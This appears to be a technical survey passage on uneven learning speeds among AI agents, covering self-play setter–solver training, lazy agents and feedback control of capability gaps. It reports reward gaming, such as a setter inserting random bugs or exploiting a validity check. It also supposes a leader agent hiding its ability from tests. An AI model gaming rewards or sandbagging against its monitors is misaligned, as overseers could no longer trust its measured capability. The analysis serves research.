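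These two runs differed only in relative speed, so comparing them isolates its effect. However, a factor of 500 is very large, and they do not show how small a difference would be enough. Extortion can also succeed without a speed difference, in a single tiny population. With the settings Hilbe and colleagues used, it lost its advantage in populations of more than about ten, and many groups of AI agents are smaller than that.

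*Learning, evolution and population dynamics* (Jost and Li, 2010) describes a bargaining game in which the faster side wins. A buyer and a seller each name a number from 0 to 50. If the buyer's number is at least as high as the seller's, they make a deal. The seller then earns its own number, and the buyer earns 50 minus its own. Play can settle on any price, because once everyone on one side insists on it, the other side can do no better than agree.

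Jost and Li gave each side 400 players and varied how many rounds a side played before its better half became the parents of the next generation. When each player carried a fixed number, selecting after every round worked best. If the other side is still bidding nearly at random, some player will soon get a very favourable deal by luck. A population that selects quickly can spread that player's number and settle on it before the other side has settled. When the players used more complicated strategies that learned from experience, the results were inconclusive, because quick selection left each player less time to learn.

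These results fit together if the advantage comes from being the first to hold firm on favourable terms. A fast population can do this by settling on those terms early, and a slow one can already be holding them when the fast one starts adapting to it. Which population gains the advantage depends on details of the interaction. *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects* (Gao, Li and Wang, 2015) found that a reward mechanism, unequal payoffs or unequal numbers of partners could each shift the advantage from one side to the other. *Mutualism and Evolutionary Multiplayer Games* (Gokhale, 2013) adds that the original result assumed encounters between two individuals and may not hold in larger groups, so it is uncertain whether a slow agent would have this advantage in a team of five.

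The reason one side evolves more slowly also matters. *The red queen and king in finite populations* (Veller, Hayward and colleagues, 2017) traced the slower side's long-term advantage mainly to weaker selection, meaning that differences in payoff have less effect on who reproduces. Mutation rates and generation times had little effect. The nearest equivalent of weak selection in AI is an agent whose updates depend only slightly on how well it has been doing. If the parallel holds, capping the number of updates would do little to change how two cooperating agents divide their gains. In contests where one side's gain is the other's loss, Veller and colleagues found that faster evolution of any kind helped.

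### Whether rivals can copy the leader

Fu and colleagues also examined whether the gaps between agents grew. For each task, they calculated the correlation between the round number and the spread of the agents' scores. A positive correlation means the gaps tended to grow over the rounds.

| Task | Type | Correlation of round with spread | Correlation of round with average score |
|---|---|---|---|
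| OIBench | Objective score | +0.42 | +0.79 |
| SWE-Perf | Objective score | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| Gomoku | Game | −0.05 | +0.42 |
| Texas Hold'em | Game | −0.81 | +0.75 |
| Bridge | Game | −0.82 | +0.24 |
| Chess | Game | +0.55 | −0.74 |

Fu and colleagues conclude that objective scores let strong agents extend their lead, whereas in games weaker agents can catch up by imitating winning strategies. The figures support this only weakly. Gomoku shows almost no trend, and in chess the gap between agents widened while their average score fell. Fu and colleagues ran the main experiment once, for four rounds. With four data points, a correlation must exceed about 0.95 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and none of the correlations here does.

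Copying alone also cannot explain the contrast, because the agents could read each other's code in both types of task. In a further test, Fu and colleagues had each agent write its second-round program twice, once with access to its rivals' code and once with only its own results to learn from. The clearest case of catching up by copying was on OIBench, which has an objective score. Qwen's agent rose from 0.10 in the first round to 0.40 with its rivals' code, but scored 0.08 without it. Claude's agent also benefited in Gomoku, where it was already close to the top. Its score rose from 0.81 to 0.95 with the other agents' code and fell to 0.52 without it.

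The other four agents did not improve on their first programs when they had their rivals' code, with one exception. GPT's agent gained 0.01 on OIBench, but it did even better there without the code. In Texas Hold'em, DeepSeek's and Doubao's agents abandoned their own approach to imitate others, yet their scores hardly changed over the four rounds. Access to a leader's work is therefore not enough to keep agents evenly matched, because the slower agents must be able to use it and the leader may learn the most from the others.

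### Dominance between agents that learn at the same speed

One agent can come to dominate another even if both learn at the same speed. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied ReMA, a system in which two agents take turns solving mathematical problems, one planning and monitoring the work and the other carrying out the calculations. Both use the same model with different instructions, so every training update changes both at once. As training went on, the calculating agent began to return blank replies or repeat what the planner had written, and the planner ended up doing almost all the reasoning. Researchers call an agent like the calculating one a lazy agent.

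Counting turns would not reveal the problem, because the two agents alternate and always have half each. Zhang and colleagues instead measured influence directly. They prevented the model from attending to one agent's message and compared its predictions for the next message with those it made when the earlier message was visible. They measured influence as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of predictions, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The divergence is zero if hiding a message makes no difference. Before training, both agents had substantial influence. During training, the calculating agent's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero.

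Zhang and colleagues trace the change to the training rule. The model attempts each problem several times, and training strengthens the choices that led to better-than-average attempts. To keep long exchanges from counting for more than short ones, the rule divides each attempt's contribution by its number of turns. Suppose two attempts reach the right answer, one in two turns and the other in six. Each turn of the short attempt has a weight of 1/2, and each turn of the long one has a weight of 1/6, so training reinforces the short attempt's choices three times as strongly, other things being equal. Early in training, exchanges with a lazy agent had fewer turns, so the rule favoured them.

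This explanation works for successful attempts. For failures, dividing by the number of turns gives each turn of a short attempt a larger weight, and so a larger penalty, although Zhang and colleagues say that the explanation still holds because short failures are penalised less. The rule should therefore encourage laziness most when short attempts often succeed.

The remedy, Dr. MAMR, makes three changes. It removes the division by the number of turns. It also rewards messages that influence the next step, and estimates that influence by averaging over similar messages from different attempts, so that the estimate depends less on exact wording. Finally, it lets the calculating agent discard its earlier work and start again, and rewards it if restarting makes a correct final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely. With all three changes, the influence of both agents grew during training.

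The remedy also improved results. The table shows average scores on seven mathematical benchmarks for two model sizes, measured in billions of parameters.

| Model size | One trained agent | Two agents, ReMA | Two agents, Dr. MAMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 55.1% | 52.0% | 58.4% |
| 14 billion | 58.1% | 57.2% | 62.5% |

With the original training, two agents did worse on average than one, though some of the individual differences are small. On MATH500, a set of 500 problems, the untrained pair scored 75.0% and the ReMA pair 74.4%, a difference of three problems. Telling the agents not to give trivial replies raised the score to 75.6%, and Dr. MAMR raised it to 78.4%. When Zhang and colleagues put the division by turns back into Dr. MAMR, its score on a set of olympiad problems dropped from 52.3% to 47.9%. Leaving out the reward for influence instead lowered it to 45.3%, so correcting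 the training rule was not enough alone.

A cap on updates could not have prevented this kind of dominance, since neither agent was updating faster than the other. A monitor would have to measure influence, and few training methods do so for single messages. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) catalogues 84 works on training teams of agents and related topics. Two of them give credit to individual messages, and only one of those estimates what would have happened without the message. Influence also differs from usefulness, because a misleading message can change the next step as much as a helpful one. A scheme that rewarded influence alone might therefore teach a lazy agent to interfere instead of helping. Dr. MAMR partly guards against this by continuing to reward correct final answers.

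## What happens when one learner outpaces another

Agents that learn by competing, or by solving tasks that another agent sets, need opponents and tasks of suitable difficulty. If one agent gets far ahead, the results become so predictable that neither side learns much from them. Researchers in evolutionary computing call this disengagement. It can stop the slower agent from catching up even if both have the same capacity to learn.

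### How the learning signal disappears

Suppose a language model learns by trial and error. For each task, the training program samples eight attempts and gives each one a reward of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Lu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Search Self-play*, use a common rule that compares each attempt with the average of its group:

$$A_j = r_j - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} r_k$$

Here $r_j$ is the reward for attempt $j$, $n$ is the number of attempts and $A_j$ is the attempt's advantage. As with ReMA, training strengthens the choices in above-average attempts and weakens those in below-average ones. If six of the eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.75, so each success has an advantage of +0.25 and each failure −0.75. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing from the task, even though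 it takes as much computing time as any other.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that all eight have the same result is

$$p^8 + (1-p)^8$$

| Success rate | Tasks that teach nothing | Useful tasks in a batch of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 496 |
| 80% | 17% | 416 |
| 90% | 43% | 285 |
| 95% | 66% | 168 |
| 99% | 92% | 39 |

The formula is symmetric, so a success rate of 5% wastes as many tasks as one of 95%. Larger groups waste fewer tasks but need more compute. With 64 attempts per task, a success rate of 99% would still waste about 53% of tasks while using eight times the compute.

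The same arithmetic applies when two agents learn by playing each other in groups of eight matches. While they are evenly matched, almost every group contains both wins and losses, and both agents can learn from the difference. Once A wins 95% of the time, it wins all eight matches in two thirds of the groups, and at 99% it does so in more than nine in ten. B cannot learn from these groups because it cannot tell which of its eight losing attempts came closest to working. A stops improving from them too, so the gap remains.

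Evolving populations disengage in a similar way. If every member gets the same score, selection cannot favour any of them, and their traits drift at random. A more finely graded score postpones the problem. Simione and Nolfi, for example, scored prey by how long they stayed free, so two prey that were both caught could still get different scores.

### Earlier remedies

One remedy is to stop rewarding total victory. Cartlidge and Bullock proposed this in *Combating Coevolutionary Disengagement by Reducing Parasite Virulence* (2004), taking the idea from natural parasites, which may do better if they do not kill every host. A competitor that scores $x$, on a scale from 0 to 1, has fitness

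$$f(x) = \frac{2x}{\lambda} - \frac{x^2}{\lambda^2}$$

where $\lambda$, between 0.5 and 1, sets the virulence. Fitness is highest at $x = \lambda$. With $\lambda = 1$, it pays to win as much as possible. With $\lambda = 0.75$, a competitor that scores 0.75 has a fitness of 1, while one with a perfect score has only 0.89. Selection therefore favours competitors that sometimes lose, and the other side continues to see both wins and losses. Cartlidge and Bullock found that reduced virulence could prevent disengagement in both simple and complex problems. It cannot easily reverse it, because competitors that all have perfect scores also all have the same fitness, whatever the value of $\lambda$. It also holds back the stronger side, which is acceptable for a practice opponent but less so for an agent that people use for its ability.

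Another option is to leave the rewards alone and change the opponents. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes how AlphaStar did this. Its league contained the agents in training and frozen copies of earlier ones. The league chose an agent's opponents in proportion to weights, each calculated from the agent's probability $x$ of beating that opponent. The formula $(1-x)^k$, with $k$ positive, favoured the hardest opponents, while $x(1-x)$ favoured opponents of similar strength. The table applies both formulas to three opponents, taking $k = 2$.

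| Agent's win rate against the opponent | Share of matches under $(1-x)^2$ | Share of matches under $x(1-x)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.2% | 12% |
| 50% | 24% | 65% |
| 10% | 76% | 23% |

The second formula equals the variance of a win-or-loss result, so it gives the most matches to the opponents whose results are least predictable. AlphaStar used it for "main exploiters", agents trained to find weaknesses in the main agents. An exploiter that won less than 20% of its games against a current main agent practised against that agent's earlier versions. When an exploiter beat the main agents more than 70% of the time, or reached its time limit, AlphaStar saved a copy and reset the exploiter to a starting version trained on human games. This kept opponents at a useful level without slowing the main agents. AlphaStar's league was designed to make the main agents strong rather than to keep its members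 equal.

In *Multiagent Learning Using a Variable Learning Rate* (2002), Bowling and Veloso varied how fast an agent learns. Under their principle, "Win or Learn Fast" (WoLF), an agent changes its strategy slowly when it is winning and quickly when it is losing. An agent is winning if its current strategy earns more against its opponent's current strategy than an equilibrium strategy would. Because an agent usually does not know the equilibrium, the practical version compares its current strategy with the average of its past strategies instead.

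In matching pennies, two agents that each keep adjusting towards the better choice in tiny steps of equal size circle the equilibrium without reaching it. Under WoLF they spiral inwards. Each full cycle multiplies their distance from the equilibrium by

$$\left(\frac{\text{learning rate when winning}}{\text{learning rate when losing}}\right)^2$$

If both agents learn twice as fast when losing, each cycle cuts their distance to the equilibrium to a quarter of what it was. Bowling and Veloso proved that two agents following the idealised rule converge to an equilibrium in any two-player, two-action game.

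WoLF is attractive for balancing because each agent can slow itself down using only its own record, whereas an automatic controller would need to measure the gap between the agents from outside. However, WoLF assumes the payoffs are fixed and both agents follow the rule, and an operator who wants their agent to win outright has little reason to adopt it. It also steadies the agents' strategies without making the agents equally capable.

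### Language models that set their own problems

Most of the recent evidence comes from language models that train without human-written exercises. One role, the setter (also called the challenger, proposer or questioner), writes problems, and another, the solver, tries to answer them. R-Zero, which Huang, Yu and colleagues introduced in 2025, starts with two copies of the same model. It alternates between training the setter with the solver frozen and training the solver on the new problems with the setter frozen.

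R-Zero has no answer key. As Li, He and colleagues (2026) explain in *R-Diverse*, the solver answers each problem several times, and the most common answer becomes the label for training. If $s$ is the fraction of attempts that give this answer, the setter earns

$$\min(s,\; 1-s)$$

minus a penalty for repetitive problems. The reward peaks when half the attempts agree, so it pushes the setter towards problems at the edge of the solver's ability. This builds in a form of balance, since the setter gains nothing by defeating the solver completely.

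R-Zero's gains do not last. Li and colleagues ran it for five iterations on two sizes of the Qwen3 model and compared its average score on seven mathematical benchmarks with that of R-Diverse, their modified version.

| Model and method | Before training | After 3 iterations | After 5 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, R-Zero | 42.6 | 49.1 | 42.9 |
| 4 billion parameters, R-Diverse | 42.6 | 50.7 | 52.6 |
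| 8 billion parameters, R-Zero | 49.2 | 54.7 | 53.1 |
| 8 billion parameters, R-Diverse | 49.2 | 55.4 | 56.5 |

The smaller model lost almost everything it had gained, while the larger one lost about 1.6 points.

The evidence suggests that the cause is not disengagement, in which one side wins nearly every time. *DARC* (Fan, Ye and Lin, 2026) reran R-Zero and tested solvers from each iteration on problems from each setter, using another model's answers as the key. In the pairings used in training, solvers answered about 44% of the problems correctly, so neither side was doing so. That average could come from a mixture of trivial and impossible problems, but R-Zero rewards the setter for avoiding both.

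Li and colleagues blame repetition. R-Zero's penalty compares the wording of problems within one batch, so the setter can reuse problems from earlier batches or change the story while keeping the same calculation. The researchers used GPT-4o to compare new problems with the most similar earlier ones, and the share classified as repeats rose from 71% to 84% for R-Zero. It fell from 59% to 53% for R-Diverse, which stores earlier problems and compares solution methods instead of wording. Removing both the penalty based on these stored problems and the replay of old problems during training lowered the smaller model's final score from 52.6 to 49.6.

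The R-Diverse setter and solver also improved together. The untrained model solved 47.5% of the problems from the first iteration and 39.0% of those from the fifth, so the problems had become harder. The final solver solved 60.5% and 50.5%, respectively. But each new setter's problems had a success rate of 47% to 50.5% with the solver it had trained against. As with historical cross-play between rivals, the current success rate alone would not have shown that both sides had improved.

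*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) also reports that R-Zero's problems became less varied. Their measure of variety fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps. It later rose, but mainly because the problems had become much longer. A middling success rate alone therefore doesn't show that two learners are still teaching each other something useful.

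### When a setter's improvement backfires

Fan and colleagues offer another explanation for R-Zero's instability, which is that the setter is always adapting to a solver that is about to change. They prove this for a simplified model. A solver has ability $\phi$, a problem has difficulty $\tau$, and the chance of success is

$$v = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\phi - \tau)}}$$

The solver's chance of success, $v$, is 50% when a problem's difficulty equals the solver's ability. The setter's reward is $-|v - \tfrac{1}{2}|$, so it does best by setting problems at exactly that level. After the setter takes one small step to improve its reward, the solver's ability rises from $\phi$ to $\phi + \eta$.

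The theorem applies if nearly all the setter's problems have a difficulty close to $\phi + \delta$, where $0 < \delta < \eta$. This places them above the solver's old ability and below its new one. Let $J_{\text{new}}$ be the setter's expected reward against the updated solver, and $\alpha$ the size of the setter's step. Then, for a small enough step,

$$J_{\text{new}}(\text{after the step}) - J_{\text{new}}(\text{before the step}) \leq -c\,\alpha < 0$$

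where $c$ is a positive number that depends on $\eta$ and $\delta$. A step that improved the setter against the old solver makes it worse against the new one.

For example, let the solver's ability rise from 0 to 1 while the setter lowers the difficulty from 0.3 to 0.2.

| Difficulty of the problems | Old solver's success rate | New solver's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3, before the setter's step | 43% | 67% |
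| 0.2, after the setter's step | 45% | 69% |

The problems were slightly too hard for the old solver, so making them easier moved its success rate towards 50%. They were already too easy for the new solver, so the same change moved its success rate further from 50%.

This happens within a range of width $\eta$, the solver's gain in one round, so the faster the solver improves, the more likely a setter's update is to backfire. Outside the range, the update helps in both rounds. If the problems are too hard even for the new solver, both the old and new solvers benefit from easier ones, and if they are too easy even for the old solver, both benefit from harder ones.

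The theorem covers only one dimension of difficulty and one step, and the setter can correct itself in the next round, so it does not prove that joint training must fail. But the same model suggests how a temporary lag could become disengagement. When the solver is ahead, the setter's reward changes with difficulty at the rate $v(1-v)$, which is about 0.25 when the success rate is near 50% but falls to 0.05 at 95% and 0.01 at 99%. The further the setter falls behind, the less its reward pushes it towards harder problems.

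In the rerun of R-Zero, the third setter wrote harder problems, the fourth wrote problems that were easier for every solver, and the fifth wrote harder ones again. This pattern fits the theory, but noisy labels or repetitive problems could also have caused it.

### How a strong setter can leave nothing to learn

A setter can also be too clever. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, trained one model to put bugs into real software and then repair them. If a fraction $s$ of the repair attempts succeeds, the setter earns

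$$r = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the bug fails validity checks} \\ -0.8 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - 1.8s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The setter is rewarded most when the solver succeeds rarely but not never. Because the solver gets only eight attempts, a target success rate too close to zero risks eight failures and the penalty. Wei and colleagues put the best target at around 20%, but working through the formula gives 26%.

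They then argue that a sufficiently capable setter could hit this target without teaching the solver anything. It could add code that makes the program fail at random with the desired probability, and scramble the rest of the software so the solver cannot find the change. The solver's best response would be to do nothing. The training rule would still update the model based on successes and failures, but these would be due to luck.

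A less powerful setter could concentrate on one kind of problem whose difficulty is easy to adjust. If the solver struggles with long multiplication, for instance, the setter could add digits whenever the solver improves. The success rate would stay on target while the solver practised one narrow skill. Monitoring only success rates would reveal neither strategy.

These possibilities are theoretical, and in the experiment, training raised the model's score by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, two sets of real software problems. Wei and colleagues still recommend keeping the setter close to its initial instructions and basing its problems on large and varied collections of real code. They also argue against training the setter to the point of fully mastering the game. A stronger chess player gives its opponent a better test, but a setter that gets better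 at its game does not necessarily become a better teacher.

### Joint training and fixed opponents

A changing setter causes so much trouble that a fixed one might be safer. Lu and colleagues tested this with a model that answers questions by using a search engine. The setter starts from a known answer, searches for facts about it, and writes a question that leads to that answer. It gets a higher reward when the solver fails.

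To stop the setter from winning with questions that have no clear answer, the system first checks that the solver can answer them when given the setter's own search results. A setter could cheat this check by finding five biographies and asking who was born first, which makes sense only to someone who has the same five pages. Lu and colleagues therefore mix unrelated documents into the search results.

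| Training of the Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct model | Average score on seven benchmarks |
|---|---|
| No further training | 41.5 |
| Setter only | 41.7 |
| Solver only, with a fixed setter | 44.2 |
| Setter and solver together | 49.5 |

With a fixed setter, the solver's success rate in training soon levelled off near 90%. At that rate, all eight answers in a group would be correct 43% of the time, leaving the solver nothing to learn from that group. Its scores on two separate benchmarks rose and then fell, which suggests that it had adapted too closely to the fixed setter's questions. In joint training, its success rate rose and then dipped slightly as the questions became harder, while its benchmark scores kept improving.

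Wei and colleagues likewise found that joint training on inserting and repairing bugs worked better than training only on repairs, even though the repair-only model practised on bugs from earlier joint runs. Training only on inserting bugs made the model worse at repairing them. In both comparisons, the setter and solver are one model with different instructions, so joint training also gives that model more varied practice. The benefit may therefore not come entirely from the two roles keeping pace with each other.

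### Comparing the remedies

R-Zero's target of a 50% success rate wastes the fewest tasks, but the exact value may matter little. With eight attempts per task, any success rate between 20% and 80% leaves at least 83% of tasks useful. Wei and colleagues found that a simpler reward, which checked only whether the setter's bug was valid and ignored the solver's success rate, did almost as well as the full reward. They suggest that eight attempts give too noisy a signal for the setter to learn what makes a bug suitably difficult.

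Filtering controls difficulty more directly, by discarding problems that are too easy or too hard for the solver. Yu and colleagues keep problems that the solver answers correctly 30% to 70% of the time. Their system, R-Few, also shows the setter up to five human-written examples as it writes each problem, to keep the problems varied and sensible.

In R-Few, the setter trains for 5 steps and the solver then trains for 10. Li and colleagues use 5 and 15. Yu and colleagues give efficiency as their reason, because one update changes the solver's ability too little to justify rewriting the problems each time. These schedules also look like attempts to balance the speeds of the two learners, but that is not the reason given. The solver's success rate dropped sharply whenever new problems arrived, then recovered as training continued.

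A ratio of 5 to 10 fixes how often each agent updates but not how fast it improves, so the setter can still pull ahead if it improves more with each step. Updating the setter more often would reduce the lag that Fan and colleagues describe, but would take more compute. Running fewer solver steps per round would also reduce the lag, but by slowing the learner that the training is meant to improve.

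Many tasks, such as writing an essay, have no answer that a program can check. *Multi-Agent Evolve* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses one model as setter, solver and judge. The judge scores both the problems and the answers. The setter's reward depends on the problem's quality as well as its difficulty, so the setter gains less from posing an impossible problem than it would if only difficulty counted. The system improved a model with 3 billion parameters by an average of 4.54%. However, the judge is rewarded only for putting its output in the right format, so its training doesn't directly reward accurate judgements.

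A judge can fall behind as well. Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) point out in *J-Zero* that a fixed judge eventually cannot tell the solver's better answers from its worse ones, and the learning signal disappears even if the setter keeps up. They therefore train the judge too, on pairs of answers they rank in advance. They assume that the solver's answer to a problem is better than the setter's in some pairs, and that an answer built from smaller subproblems is better than one written in a single attempt in others.

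Chu and colleagues report gains from their method through at least ten iterations, while the methods they compared it with declined after two. Their first kind of pair depends on the solver staying better than the setter at answering problems. If the setter caught up, training on these pairs would give the judge a preference with no basis. The judge is therefore a third learner whose progress has to keep pace with the others.

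*Freezing the setter.* After diagnosing the instability, Fan and colleagues built DARC to remove its source. DARC first trains a setter to write problems at a requested level of difficulty, as measured by a fixed model. It then freezes the setter and trains the solver on problems ordered from easy to hard. Across three models and nine benchmarks, DARC raised average scores by 10.9 points over the untrained models. This gain cannot be attributed to freezing the setter alone, because DARC also gives the solver better labels, which come from a copy of the solver that can read the source document.

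Deng, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization*, do not train a setter at all. A frozen language model writes problems and then proposes changes to them. If a change raises the challenge score for the current solver by $\Delta$, the system accepts it with probability

$$\min\left(1,\; e^{\Delta/\beta}\right)$$

so it always accepts a more suitable problem and sometimes a less suitable one. A smaller $\beta$ makes it stricter. This method gave results competitive with R-Zero's in 52% to 61% less time on three models. For the two Qwen models, the R-Zero runs also started with more problems, which probably accounts for some of the difference.

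Deng and colleagues prove that an idealised version of their system makes the solver more reliable even on unfavourable mixtures of problems. The proof assumes perfect sampling, which the practical system does not achieve. It shows that the solver's single answers approach the accuracy of its initial majority vote, but not that the solver learns to find answers it could not produce before.

These results seem to conflict with those of Lu and colleagues, whose solver did much better when the setter also learned. Yu and colleagues similarly found that leaving out the setter's training hurt R-Few more than removing any other component they tested. They report a loss of 3.0 points in mathematics and 1.5 in general reasoning in their table, but 1.9 and 1.0 in their text.

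The difference may be in how the tasks change. The fixed setter in *Search Self-play* kept drawing from the same range of questions, and the solver mastered them. DARC and the method of Deng and colleagues also use a fixed setter, but they adjust which problems the solver receives. If this explanation is right, the tasks have to change as the solver improves, but the setter does not have to learn. A designer could then avoid a race between two learners by letting only the solver evolve.

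### From two roles to many agents

The arithmetic of disengagement applies to any number of agents, because it depends only on how often each one succeeds. The lag that Fan and colleagues describe may also apply, since an agent may be adapting to behaviour that its rival is about to abandon.

Other results are harder to transfer. In *Search Self-play*, *Multi-Agent Evolve* and Wei and colleagues' system, every role uses the same model, so an update to one role changes the others. Independent agents can improve separately, so one can outpace the rest in a way that roles sharing a model cannot. R-Zero does train separate models, but it rewards the setter for staying close to the solver's level. A company's agent normally has no such incentive to stay close to its competitors' level.

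These experiments also measure success by the solver's benchmark scores. The setter and solver have fixed jobs and do not compete for users, money or computing power, so the experiments cannot show whether one would take over the other's share. Their developers decide when each role trains and what it trains on, but perhaps nobody could do this for agents that belong to different companies.

Having more agents could make disengagement less damaging. If one of five agents beats the others 99% of the time but those four are evenly matched, the four can still learn from each other, though the leader would learn little from playing them. AlphaStar's league also had a variety of opponents, but a central program chose the matches.

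In a market, the leader may instead learn from the work it does for users. Suppose that on most available tasks, the leader succeeds half the time and a slower agent 1% of the time. Even if both attempt every task eight times, the leader learns from 99% of these tasks and the slower agent from about 8%. Disengagement then affects only the slower agent, and the leader continues to improve. An orchestrator could help the slower agent by sending it easier tasks, if there are enough of them and users accept the extra cost.

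## Feedback control of the gap between agents

A feedback controller measures how far something is from a target and adjusts an input to bring it closer, as a thermostat does with a heater. To balance two agents, a controller could measure the gap between their abilities, then slow the leader or help the follower by an amount that depends on its size. Engineers can use control theory, the study of such controllers, to work out how small the controller can keep the gap and when its corrections would make the imbalance worse.

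### The parts of the loop

The feedback loop needs a measurement of the gap between agents, a target for that gap, a rule that turns the difference between the two into a correction, and an input that applies the correction to the agents. Historical cross-play or a fixed set of tests could supply the measurement, and the controller could adjust any of several inputs.

| Input | What it changes | Main weakness |
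|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | How far each training step moves the model | Has no effect on an agent that changes only its prompts or tools |
| Update frequency | How many lasting changes the agent makes | Does not limit the gain from each change |
| Computing power | How many attempts and training steps fit into a round | Agents differ in how well they use it |
| Access to data | What the agent can learn from | The agent keeps what it has already learned |

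The target may be a limit on the leader's share of the work. If two agents receive work in proportion to their ability $a$, the leader's share $s$ determines the gap $g$ in log ability:

$$g = \ln\frac{a_{\text{leader}}}{a_{\text{follower}}} = \ln\frac{s}{1-s}$$

Limiting the leader to 60% of the work allows a gap $g$ of up to about 0.41, at which the leader is 1.5 times as able as the follower. Measuring the gap as a logarithm is convenient because a steady percentage difference in speed then widens $g$ by the same amount every round.

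### The gap that remains

Suppose the gap would grow by $d$ each round without a controller, and the controller reduces it by $k$ times its measured value. Then

$$g_{t+1} = g_t + d - k\,g_t$$

The gap stops changing when the correction $k\,g$ equals $d$, so it settles at $d/k$. With $d = 0.02$ and $k = 0.05$, the gap settles at 0.4, and the leader ends up about 1.5 times as able as the follower. If the agents start equal, the gap reaches half of its final value after about 14 rounds and 90% after about 45.

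This kind of rule, called proportional control, never closes the gap completely, because the leader's advantage persists and the controller offsets it only while there is a gap. A higher gain, $k$, leaves a smaller gap. To hold the leader to 55% of the work instead of 60%, the designer would have to double the gain to about 0.1.

A gain above 1 makes each correction overshoot, so the gap swings from one side of its settled value to the other. Above 2, each swing is larger than the last. A high gain also makes the controller react more strongly to noise in its readings.

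### Acting on old measurements

If an evaluation takes $L$ rounds, the controller has to act on the gap as it was $L$ rounds ago:

$$g_{t+1} = g_t + d - k\,g_{t-L}$$

The gap still settles at $d/k$ if it settles at all. To find out whether it does, let $e_t$ be its distance from that value, so that $e_{t+1} = e_t - k\,e_{t-L}$. Trying solutions of the form $e_t = z^t$ gives

$$z^L(1-z) = k$$

The loop is stable if every solution $z$ is smaller than 1 in absolute value. As the gain increases, the loop reaches the edge of stability when a solution has an absolute value of exactly 1, which corresponds to an oscillation that neither grows nor fades. Writing this solution as $z = e^{i\theta}$ and comparing the angles on both sides gives $\theta = \pi/(2L+1)$. Comparing the absolute values then gives the range of stable gains:

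$$0 < k < 2\sin\!\left(\frac{\pi}{2(2L+1)}\right)$$

A designer would normally want to keep the gain $k$ well below this limit, because the gap oscillates for a long time near it. The gap settles without oscillating only if $k$ is at most $L^L/(L+1)^{L+1}$ (or 1 if there is no delay). The last column of the table shows how far ahead the leader ends up at the largest such gain, again with $d = 0.02$.

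| Delay in rounds | Stable for gains below | No swings up to | Leader's ability relative to the follower's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1.02 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.08 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.067 | 1.35 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.035 | 1.77 |
| 20 | 0.077 | 0.018 | 3.05 |

Delay causes swings because the controller keeps slowing the leader after the gap has closed. By the time the readings show that the follower has caught up, it may be well ahead. With a delay of five rounds and a gain at the stability limit, one full swing takes 22 rounds.

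For long delays, the smallest gap that the controller can hold without swings is about 2.7 times the lead that builds up during the delay. The monitor in the earlier example needed seven weeks to detect an improvement. If the gap grows by 0.02 a week, a controller with that delay can hold the leader to about 1.5 times the follower's ability. If the gap grows by 0.02 a day, the delay spans 49 rounds, and that limit rises to about 15 times. More frequent updates would cause this difference only if they also made the gap grow faster.

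Besides using quicker but cruder measurements, a designer can slow down all the agents until evaluation can keep up. *Learning Equilibrium with Estimated Payoffs in Population Games* (2024) supports this idea in a related setting, where agents choose tasks based on imperfect estimates of each task's payoff. Adjusting how often the agents reconsidered their choices reduced the effect of estimation errors on whether they reached equilibrium.

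### Closing the remaining gap

A controller can remove the remaining gap by also responding to the sum of all past gaps. Engineers call this integral control. With a second gain $q$ and no delay, the rule becomes

$$g_{t+1} = g_t + d - k\,g_t - q\sum_{j=0}^{t-1} g_j$$

As long as there is a gap, the sum keeps growing, and so does the correction. The loop can settle only when the gap is zero, and by then the accumulated sum alone provides the correction needed to offset the leader's advantage.

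With $k = 0.05$, the largest $q$ that avoids swings is $k^2/4$, or 0.000625. If the agents start equal, the gap peaks at about 0.3 after 40 rounds and falls below 0.03 by round 200. A larger $q$ closes the gap sooner, but the follower then overtakes the leader for a while. For $k$ below 2, the loop is stable only if $q$ is smaller than $k$. Integral control without the proportional term therefore produces growing swings in this model.

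The running sum also causes problems when an input reaches its limit. If the controller has already stopped the leader's updates and the gap remains, the sum keeps growing even though the leader cannot slow any further. The controller then keeps the leader stopped until the excess is gone, long after the follower has caught up. Engineers call this windup and usually prevent it by freezing the sum while the input is at its limit.

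Integral control also removes only the *measured* gap. If tests understate the leader's log ability by 0.3, perhaps because the leader hides some of its ability, the controller will settle at a measured gap of zero while the leader is still 1.35 times as able as the follower.

### Braking the leader or helping the follower

The equations are the same whether the controller slows the leader or speeds up the follower, but total progress is very different. Suppose the leader's log ability grows by 0.03 a round and the follower's by 0.01. The table shows their abilities after 100 rounds as multiples of their common starting ability, with $k = 0.05$ and no delay.

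| Correction | Leader | Follower | Leader relative to follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.1 | 2.7 | 7.4 |
| Brake the leader | 4.0 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| Help the follower | 20.1 | 13.5 | 1.5 |
| Half of each | 9.0 | 6.1 | 1.5 |

Braking eventually slows the leader to the follower's speed, while helping raises the follower to the leader's speed. In this example, braking leaves the leader with one fifth of the ability it would otherwise have had and does not improve the follower.

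Helping the follower usually takes resources, however. Suppose each agent starts with one unit of computing power and its speed is proportional to its computing power. Moving half a unit from the leader to the follower then makes both improve by 0.015 a round. That is faster than the 0.01 that braking gives, but only half the leader's original speed.

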